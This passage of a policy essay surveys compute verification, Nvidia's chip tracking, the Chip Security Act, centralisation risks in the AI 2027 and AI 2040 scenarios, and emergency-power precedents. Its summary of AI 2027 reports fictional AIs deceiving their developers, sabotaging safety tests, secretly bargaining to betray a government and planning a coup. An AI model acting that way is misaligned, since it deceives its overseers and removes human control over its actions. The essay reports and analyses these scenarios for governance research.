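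Rerunning declared jobs, as MIRI's draft also suggests, exposes their code and data to the verifier. The two sides could do this in a data centre that both trust not to leak, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". The verifier could instead use software to guess from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy for one such method when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Even if nobody cheated and the method were equally accurate on training and ordinary jobs, it would wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 ordinary jobs, and the verifier might then want to inspect their code and data.

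Attestation is meant to avoid this. It relies on a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The environment can sign a statement that a particular program ran, or potentially that a training run stayed below a limit, without disclosing the model or the data. The verifier checks the signature against keys that the manufacturer fused into the chip. The H100 has such an environment, but Ansari reports that it could not yet cover work spread over many chips, as all frontier training is. Attackers have also repeatedly broken into similar environments on Intel's processors, sometimes by measuring the chip's timing or power use.

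A more ambitious version places a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world. It would monitor every instruction but report only whether the owner had followed the rule. This could keep much of what the chip was doing private from inspectors, unless someone changed what the processor was programmed to report. Its designers recommend open-source components so that outsiders can examine it.

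### What exists in late 2026

By early December 2026, companies had deployed some of the monitoring but nothing resembling the soft pause.

| Mechanism | What a checker learns | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia software in use, and separate prototypes |
| Data-centre records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | In use commercially, but without independent verification |
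| Repeating declared jobs | The code and data of the jobs checked | Proposed for treaties |
| Attestation | That an approved program ran | In use for cloud security, but not ready for treaties |
| Shared signatures to run chips | Nothing about the work | Proposed, with no prototype |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports where chips are, how much power they draw and how heavily customers use them. It cannot switch chips off, a choice Nvidia made to calm fears of a hidden kill switch, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. By early November 2026, it reportedly required the software of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in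 Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it so that American officials could verify the chips' identity and location.

This is a mild case of a tool spreading beyond its original purpose in less than a year. Its reach is still small. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts it at more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would take effect or exactly how it would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

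Congress was close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes that version as light regulation because it did not require location trackers or remote shut-off and let companies count some existing practices as compliance.

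The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s.

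In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America lists inspections, company statements and location signals as possible methods. The bill is meant to keep chips from China, so it would not slow American developers, and it gives international bodies no role. It could still help a later slowdown by establishing where exported chips are. It would also give the US government a register that other countries could not audit.

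### Whether private computing could survive

The soft pause stops every use of the chips, including medical research and ordinary business, which is a reason to keep it short. Because it does not try to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones, the objection in the essay on draconian measures does not apply to it. Location checks do not examine what the chips are used for either, and compute accounting, like MIRI's draft, is meant to detect only large training runs.

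The objection is much stronger against a long slowdown that allows ordinary AI to continue. Ansari lists ways to make a model more capable while staying under a limit on training, such as teaching it with the outputs of a larger model or letting it compute for longer when it answers. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring the use of finished models difficult but critical to many possible agreements. They think power readings and similar signals would probably not be enough to classify work reliably if a determined state tried to disguise it, though temporary access to its code might help. They wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. That makes a workable treaty seem more likely, but it would again require inspectors.

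Technology inside known chips also cannot find unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that about a million chips worldwide may remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. Satellites can usually spot an unconcealed site with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks like any other building services unit.

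The missing million chips would be about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million, so Buterin's pause could miss all of them and still achieve a 90 per cent cut. A strict halt could not work with that many chips missing, because at the speed MIRI's team assumes, a hidden cluster of just 10,000 H100s would reach the limit on training compute in its draft treaty in little more than a day.

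## A slowdown enforced by a single project or a dominant state

Chip locks and inspections can stop people from training powerful AI, but a slowdown also needs someone to decide when the next system may go ahead. In several proposals, the same organisation would make that decision and build the system. The most detailed account of how this could happen is a fictional forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In its "race" ending, an AI that has escaped human control kills almost everyone in 2030. In its "slowdown" ending, people survive, but a committee of at most twenty controls the AI systems on which the world's military power depends.

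### How one company's slowdown gathers power

The endings diverge in late 2027, when OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has reason to suspect that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is deceiving it. The committee overseeing the company votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Meanwhile, DeepCent, the company at the centre of China's nationalised AI project, is catching up.

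The president tries to protect OpenBrain's lead with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry. He effectively closes the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their compute to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The heads of the other companies don't sue, because they get places in the merged project.

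A new oversight committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules, and the committee's formal orders override those of individual leaders. Every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard to plot against colleagues with an AI's help.

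This slowdown involves one company and lasts only a few months. The centralisation comes from trying to protect a shrinking lead without an agreement with China. By December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. The Chinese government fears falling hopelessly behind, so it wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the available verification, so they agree on nothing. By February 2028, the president has chosen to race.

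In July, after both countries have far more capable AIs, the AIs negotiate a deal. DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray the Chinese government for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty is a decoy that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Each country replaces its chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the secret bargain. Of the two governments, only the American one knows about the bargain. In 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs removes the Chinese Communist Party and leads to elections. Countries then join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

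American democracy survives the 2028 election partly because the committee is divided. Its members give both main parties equal help from the AI, some out of principle and some because a colleague might otherwise go to the press. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs. The vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins. The public version of the AI has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

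Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement could last. The committee would eventually have to give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy, in which case it could probably stay in power indefinitely. They find both outcomes plausible. Members who wanted to share power could alert Congress, which would have real influence if the committee was split and neither side could use the AIs freely. But other members might be ambitious, or afraid of what AI investigators would find in their past, and the AI could show them a safe and non-violent way to take over. The struggle would probably be over in 2028, before the public knew about it.

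If the committee seized power, it would meet most of the conditions for lock-in. It would have no rival abroad, it could replace disloyal officials with AIs, and its subjects would have no freer country left to envy.

The story is limited as evidence because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose every step, and they say they steered this ending towards a good outcome from a difficult starting point. It is useful for showing how a handful of people could come to hold such power without anyone planning it, since closing rival projects and protecting the lead both looked like reasonable responses to China. They call the ending a forecast and explicitly don't recommend it. Their colleague Alex Kastner, in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), describes the extreme consolidation of power in the committee as "less-than-desirable".

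### A revised plan

In July 2026 the same group, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which describes the scenario it would like to see. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This time the deal comes before superintelligence and doesn't merge the companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance slowly under a verified agreement. They would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders could check their work. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau summarises the plan as an attempt to avoid both a loss of human control and a temporary monopoly over superintelligence by a tiny group.

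So the group's answer to the danger in its first scenario is a longer slowdown with more participants, which is some evidence against treating slowdowns and centralisation as the same thing. However, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's agreement has no actual decision procedures. This is a serious gap, because whoever settled disputes over what the companies could build next might end up with much of the power the plan is meant to spread.

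A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the US government wouldn't take over the companies. It has legal powers to do so, the companies are unpopular, and a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous would be unlikely to leave it to them. *AI 2027* is a story about the temptation to do this. An agreement with China would weaken one motive for a takeover, the need to protect a US lead, but a president who wanted control for other reasons would still have the same powers.

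Society would still change under the plan. Only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an article from 80,000 Hours. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' labour would have less reason to listen to them, even if many companies owned the AI.

### Why restraint between rivals tends towards one project

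Carlsmith gives a general reason to expect centralisation. He thinks researchers need to work on advanced AI during a slowdown to learn how to make it safe, so a slowdown needs a way to approve further development as well as forbid it. A developer seeking approval would have to explain in detail why its next system was safe, which would probably reveal valuable methods.

A domestic regulator could keep those secrets, but the United States and China have no neutral party to show them to. A leak would give away the leading country's methods. It would also speed up any secret project running on hidden chips, which would shorten how long a pause would be safe.

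*AI 2027* illustrates what can happen when neither of two governments has an assessor the other would believe. In its scenario, American diplomats say that China's AI is probably disloyal to its makers and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Beijing suspects a trick and refuses. It agrees instead to run American-designed tests on its own computers. The AI passes, but the Americans suspect that the AI sabotaged the tests.

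Carlsmith's argument leaves governments with a few options, all with serious drawbacks. They could stop approving anything, which MIRI's draft treaty comes close to doing. They could pool their secrets, but then the leading country would lose its advantage and there would be less reason to keep the projects separate. Or one country could impose its decisions on the others, which would protect its secrets but require it to dominate them. Plan A calls for sharing the methods while keeping the companies separate. Carlsmith expects the leading country's security officials to find this very hard to accept.

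He describes a tendency, and allows that neutral assessors or AI-assisted verification might get around it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about inspection. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so inspectors could get read-only access and have AI agents search the records. This would make cheating harder to hide, but the records also contain methods that companies want to protect. An AI that reported only violations could solve this problem if both governments trusted it, but they would have to agree on how to build a trustworthy AI, which is much of what they already disagree about.

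There is also a safety argument for letting a central project continue. Under a complete halt, even a small hidden data centre can slowly move ahead of everyone else, which favours the country that is better at smuggling. If large monitored data centres keep running, a small secret one is unlikely to overtake them. This also supports Plan A, since several monitored companies could stay ahead of a secret project.

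### Who could abuse each arrangement

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted for atomic energy. A less ambitious version would merge only the Western companies. In 2024 Amodei instead proposed an "entente", which would give a coalition of democracies enough military superiority to set the terms for others.

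Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a stand-off that requires no central authority. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence, any state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

| Arrangement | Who could turn it to their own ends | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Its leaders, its host country or a bloc of powerful members | Other members, if they could still shut down its data centres |
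| One Western project | A president, or executives and officials acting together | Congress, the courts, whistleblowers and foreign rivals |
| Entente | The strongest member, especially if its own democracy failed | Voters, and allies who control parts of the chip supply |
| Mutual sabotage | A state that could protect its own project, or that used AI as a pretext for an attack | Retaliation by other great powers |

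Every check in the table works only while the project is not too powerful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting an international monopoly's data centres where any major power could destroy them. Doing this with MAGIC's data centres would be a strong protection in the early years. But a consortium with superintelligence might find a way to defend the sites, or persuade its members that they had no reason to attack. If its ban had also worked, nobody else would have an AI capable of resisting it.

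Merging Western AI efforts into one project would leave China as an outside rival, which makes worldwide lock-in less likely at first. In a 2024 analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively opposed such a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the race with China.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests protections for such a project, including board-approved limits on how much AI research the AIs could do on their own. It also proposes a geopolitics division with response plans for crises such as stolen models, foreign military threats and "internal power grabs". A plan for internal power grabs could help against a rogue manager, but it would do much less if the board or the president was behind the takeover, because the people carrying it out would presumably answer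 to them.

The entente has an advantage over both because its members could keep their secrets from China without asking for China's approval. They would also answer to voters, and Washington could not ignore its allies as long as it needed Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips. But the coalition would first have to race ahead of its adversaries. Amodei hoped non-democracies would eventually join voluntarily. Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could also enforce a slowdown, though Amodei's essay was not mainly about safety.

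Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal in 2024. Once the United States was clearly going to win decisively, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government accepts a generous treaty from a stronger rival and is gone two years later. Real Chinese officials could reasonably fear the same outcome, so they might attack or speed up their own work before the American lead became decisive. Carlsmith counts AI-powered military dominance, even by a democratic coalition, among his central concerns about slowdowns.

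*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues for mutual sabotage, the only one of the four designed to prevent any state from gaining a "strategic monopoly on power". This approach also builds on existing rivalries, so governments wouldn't have to create a new institution. But Carlsmith finds it dangerously unstable, partly because it stops working if a country learns to defend its data centres.

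In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent. A 40 per cent slowdown turns six months of work into ten, which helps a competitor but doesn't stop the project. The American attacks also improve as the American lead grows. If real sabotage worked this way, it would restrain the weaker side more than the leader, but the arrangement needs to prevent either side from gaining a lead so large that it can't be deterred.

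States would also have to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) suggests that they announce in advance what would trigger an intervention and how they would escalate. This would make accidents and false pretexts less likely, though governments could still disagree about whether a rival's actions met the announced conditions.

Even a stable stand-off between states would not protect citizens from their own governments. Deterrence doesn't work on terrorists, so the proposal also relies on governments keeping track of high-end chips. An authoritarian government could use its chip records and its permitted AI against its own people while its rivals left it alone. The result might resemble the world of a few durable blocs that Caplan feared, although a democratic bloc could still put pressure on the others. If worldwide lock-in is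 the only concern, mutual sabotage looks safer than the three centralised arrangements as long as the balance holds, but its main drawback is a higher risk of war.

### Whether the safeguards would work

The committee in *AI 2027* has members from government and from formerly competing companies, but they all depend on the same AIs, so the divided oversight that Carlsmith recommends could be mostly nominal. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Congress couldn't do much if all the AIs in government, industry and the armed forces opposed it. To check the project, an independent body would need to control something the project needs, such as its electricity or chips, or have a comparable AI of its own. Two competing projects would probably provide a better check than one project with a board twice the size.

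The story's shared logs protect committee members from one another, but voters get only vague answers about who controls the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest publishing the principles by which AIs give political advice, giving broad groups access to the same capabilities, and allowing the most powerful uses only when many people can monitor them. They also suggest training AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. These measures could restrain even the people in charge, but only if no small group could secretly retrain the AIs.

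Separating the people who approve AI from those who own it seems the most promising protection within a country. In *AI 2027*, one committee approves changes to the AIs, gives them orders and controls half the world's AI compute. A licensing authority could have slowed OpenBrain and its five American competitors equally while keeping them separate companies. The president merges them because he fears falling behind China, so this protection depends on an international agreement, or at least a government willing to accept a smaller lead.

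Such an agreement might be possible even between governments that disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. As Carlsmith notes, a government that doesn't believe in that risk may still want to stop a rival from trying to gain military supremacy. It would have less to gain from an agreement that gave all AI development to one project, because that project could itself be used to gain supremacy.

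A sunset clause would be hard to apply to a merged project. If the legal authority for OpenBrain's takeover expired after two years, its competitors would not automatically get back their chips, employees or research. Legislators would have to specify in advance how to divide these and who would keep the most advanced models. Congress dismantled the US government's monopoly on nuclear materials in stages, but the commission that held it could not resist. A project with superintelligence might not need Congress to renew its authority. The first renewal date would therefore have to come before the project built superintelligence, while it still needed money, electricity and legal permission from people who could refuse.

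## Whether emergency powers are given back: 2001 and 2020

Governments would be most likely to agree to a slowdown after an AI disaster or a serious scare, and they might well start with emergency powers. In a September 2026 article, Bokhari, an opponent of AI controls, compared such powers with the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and with the rules that governments imposed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The worry is that frightened people accept powers they would normally refuse, and that officials keep those powers after the fear has passed.

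### The ratchet thesis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government through two world wars and the Depression, the economist Robert Higgs argued that government expands in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but never quite to where it would have been without the crisis. New agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, the public gets used to the emergency measures, and court rulings that approved those measures become precedents. For example, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for several days in 1933, in peacetime, using a law Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies.

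But many wartime powers did end. The US government dropped most rationing and price controls within about a year of the end of the Second World War. Federal spending fell from over 40 per cent of GDP in 1944 to about 11 per cent in 1948, not far above its 1940 level. In 1993 the economist Randall Holcombe tested Higgs's thesis against federal spending and did not find the pattern it predicts. This is only a partial answer to Higgs, who cared more about the range of things a government may do, which is hard to measure, than about its budget.

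The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected in 2003 that people who believe in a ratchet rarely explain why it should turn in only one direction. Americans had more civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at the start, despite several wars. The ratchet thesis seems right about some powers and wrong about others, so it isn't enough on its own to predict what would happen to a power over AI.

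### American surveillance since 2001

Most of the Patriot Act had no end date, but Congress put a sunset clause on 16 of its surveillance provisions.

| Power | What Congress did at each expiry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 16 provisions | Made them permanent in 2006 | Never lapsed |
| The other two, on business records and "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones | Extended them six times between 2009 and 2019 | Lapsed in March 2020 |
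| Protect America Act of 2007, which allowed some wiretapping without individual warrants | Gave it one short extension | Lapsed in February 2008, and Section 702 replaced it that July |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with shorter extensions in between | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |

The expiry dates did little to restrain the business-records power while its main use was secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and few members of the public knew until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the details in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.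 The provision was due to expire weeks later, and Congress renewed it only with a ban on bulk collection. The NSA shut down a narrower replacement in 2019, but the director of national intelligence still asked Congress to make the legal authority for it permanent.

Section 702 lasted longer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a special court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, and agencies could then target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. They also collected Americans' messages with those targets, which the FBI could search without a warrant. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 350,000 in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) reports a complaint from the Electronic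 Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that agencies have extended a temporary counter-terrorism power to drugs, cybersecurity and domestic surveillance.

Reform has had some effect. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law. But officials can weaken oversight between renewals. In 2025 the FBI closed an office that watched for abuses of Section 702, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

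Politicians' views of the power often depend on who holds it. As a candidate in 2024, Donald Trump told Congress to "KILL FISA", but as president he wanted a renewal without changes, as Tuccille (2026) recounts in *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses*. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, voted for renewal under President Biden but organised against it under Trump, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026).

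### How Section 702 lapsed

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed a ten-day extension and then a 45-day one. The House also approved a three-year renewal, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Section 702 expired on 12 June, for the first time since 2008.

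The final talks broke down over Trump's choice of a housing official to run national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026), so the failure to renew Section 702 was not a considered decision to give up the power. Still, the dispute mattered because of the sunset clause. When a power is about to expire, 41 senators can usually block its renewal. If Section 702 had been permanent, its opponents would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to repeal it over the president's veto.

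The surveillance also continued past the expiry date. Orders already in force remain valid until they run out, and the court had approved a new one-year order in March, a month before the original deadline. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. After March 2027, agencies would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

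Officials and their allies in Congress are trying to restore the power before then. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress in November asking for renewal, and some senators want to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups object that attaching it would deny lawmakers a proper debate on requiring warrants. As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not settled the question. In June, two Republican committee chairs suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. That would bring the programme closer to how it began in 2001, when President Bush authorised warrantless wiretapping without asking Congress.

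So the American record gives Bokhari's comparison a fair amount of support. Most of the powers with expiry dates became permanent, and Section 702 lasted 18 years and still hasn't fully stopped. But two Patriot Act powers have been gone for more than six years, and Congress never restored bulk collection of phone records.

### Pandemic powers

Pandemic restrictions affected far more people, and most ended much sooner. The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden that measures democracy, tracked how governments in 144 countries behaved from March 2020 to June 2021. To build its index, researchers scored each government on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, police abuse, limits on the legislature and measures with no end date. They added the scores and divided by the maximum, so 0 means no violations and 1 means the worst possible (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021,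 *Pandemic backsliding*). A lockdown counted as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced.

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that the average violation score fell from 0.24 in the second quarter of 2020 to 0.18 a year later. The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19, while the number with none rose from 17 to 34. Thirty-five democracies had moderate or major violations in at least one quarter. Edgell and colleagues found no sign that governments that broke democratic standards had fewer reported deaths from Covid-19, which weakens the usual excuse that doing so saves lives.

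These figures are encouraging but can't show whether governments gave their powers back, because the data stop in June 2021, when many restrictions were still in force. A government could also improve its score by no longer abusing a law that it kept. In December 2020, 43 countries had emergency measures without a time limit. Later outcomes varied widely.

Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year sunset clause, and most of its temporary powers had ended by March 2022. But ministers had imposed most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, which is still available for the next epidemic. In the United States, officials used a 1944 health law to expel migrants at the border without hearing their asylum claims until May 2023, long after most other restrictions had ended. Several states went to court to prolong the policy because they wanted fewer migrants.

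Courts stopped some abuses early. In Malawi, judges struck down a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. After Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament, the High Court ruled the dissolution illegal, and the country's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1 by June 2021. But according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, some courts also made governments withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

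In March 2020, Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that authority in June, but the government declared another pandemic emergency in November. In May 2022, after the virus had receded, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify an emergency. The government then declared one over the war in Ukraine and extended it repeatedly, which allowed it to keep ruling by decree.

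El Salvador's judges ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary arrests under the pandemic rules. He defied them, and in May 2021 his supporters in the legislature removed the judges who had ruled against him. In March 2022 the legislature approved a state of emergency against criminal gangs that expires after 30 days unless renewed. By the end of 2025 it had renewed the emergency more than 40 times. Even a very short sunset clause can fail to limit emergency powers if the legislature does whatever the president wants.

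In June 2022, local officials in China's Henan province used the zero-covid controls to keep some bank customers from protesting about frozen deposits. They turned the health codes on the customers' phones red, which restricted their movements. The authorities punished several of those officials, which suggests that Beijing thought they had gone too far, or at least found the episode embarrassing.

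### What the studies of emergencies can show

Early in the pandemic, Anna Lührmann and her colleagues (2020) judged that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline. By the following summer, Kolvani and her co-authors thought the worst fears had not come true, though they warned about measures with no end date.

Lührmann had already studied the longer record with Bryan Rooney. Their *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Their earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same countries and years but put the increase at 59 per cent, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on how they analysed the data.

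The 75 per cent increase is relative. If 4 per cent of democracies would erode in some period without an emergency, 7 per cent would erode with one, and the other 93 per cent would not. Even if emergencies caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 43 per cent of the erosion that happened under them (0.75 ÷ 1.75), since the rest would have happened anyway.

It is also unclear how much of the difference emergencies cause. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to make that easier. A war, an attempted coup or an economic collapse could cause both an emergency and a loss of democracy. Researchers can compare countries with similar wealth or histories, but they can't easily measure a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

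Evidence from the pandemic supports this caution. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) finds that countries whose democracy was already declining were more likely to derogate from human rights treaties, which means formally suspending some of their duties. Yet these derogations had "mitigating effects". A declared emergency has limits and attracts scrutiny, and a government may do more harm without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute says India under Narendra Modi slid into "undeclared rule by executive decree", which a count of formal emergencies would partly miss.

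Good institutions did not reliably keep governments within the law either. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful states of emergency during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely where the rule of law was stronger and where constitutions gave governments more room to act in an emergency. Breaking constitutional rules is different from keeping power permanently, and many of these governments later lifted their restrictions. But we can't safely assume that a democracy would follow its own emergency rules after an AI disaster.

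### Why some powers ended

The cases differ in several ways that seem to have affected how long the powers lasted.

| Power | Visible end to the danger | Cost most voters noticed | Effective court review | Automatic expiry | Officials wanting to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records, ended 2015 | No | No | Only after the leak | Yes | Yes |
| Section 702, lapsed 2026 | No | No | Limited, mostly in secret | Yes | Yes |
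| English lockdown rules, ended 2022 | Mostly | Yes | Available, but deferential | Yes | Few |
| Hungarian rule by decree, continued under a new emergency | Yes, for the pandemic | Partly | Weak | Weak | Yes |
| A slowdown of AI | No | Some | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Probably, for monitoring |

Lockdowns were expensive and unpleasant for almost everybody, including the politicians who ordered them, and people could see hospital admissions falling. No similar figure shows whether the threat of terrorism has fallen. If there are no attacks, officials can credit the surveillance, while critics conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Most people also never notice that an agency has stored their messages, so voters put little pressure on Congress to end the collection.

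The danger from AI has no obvious end date either. Several years without a serious incident might mean that a slowdown was working or that it had never been necessary. Better training methods could also increase the danger while the restrictions were in force, so officials would have a defensible reason to extend the restrictions at every renewal.

A slowdown, however, would have richer opponents than Section 702 does. AI companies and their investors would lose a lot of money and, unlike people under surveillance, would know what they were losing. They could pay for lawsuits and lobbying, much as the companies that wanted to build reactors helped to end the American nuclear monopoly. Voters would notice their own losses less, because these would mostly be medicines and services that did not yet exist, and some voters would be glad to keep their jobs. The limits on training might therefore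 be more likely to end too early than to last forever.

The monitoring that supported those limits could be much harder to end. Most voters would notice no harm from a register of chips or a list of AI researchers, and intelligence agencies would find other uses for them. Companies might fight to train larger models again but not care much whether the government kept its lists, so the slowdown might end while the surveillance remained. To prevent this, a law could give the monitoring the same expiry date as the training limits, require officials to delete the records, and forbid any order that runs past that date. Orders of that kind let Section 702 collection continue after June 2026.

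Courts might struggle to judge whether the danger had passed. Evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon would often be secret, and a judge might hear only from the government, as usually happens in the court that supervises foreign surveillance. Companies could hire experts to challenge that evidence, but a researcher whom officials had barred from publishing would have fewer resources.

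A sunset clause is also a stronger check when the people who must vote to renew a power are not the ones who hold it. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president, who holds the emergency powers, extends it. Presidents extended the one declared in September 2001 every year for more than two decades. An independent renewal vote would be hard to arrange in a treaty with China, where the legislature does not overrule the Communist Party.

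## Two American measures of 2026: a suspended model and a proposed ban

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of the world's most advanced AI models without declaring an emergency or asking Congress. The order lasted 18 days and restricted only who could use the models. Three months after the order, two members of Congress proposed a law to ban superintelligence permanently. The law would restrict development, but it would also put more conditions on the officials in charge.

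### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a private letter to Dario Amodei. It required a licence before any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", could use either model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals.

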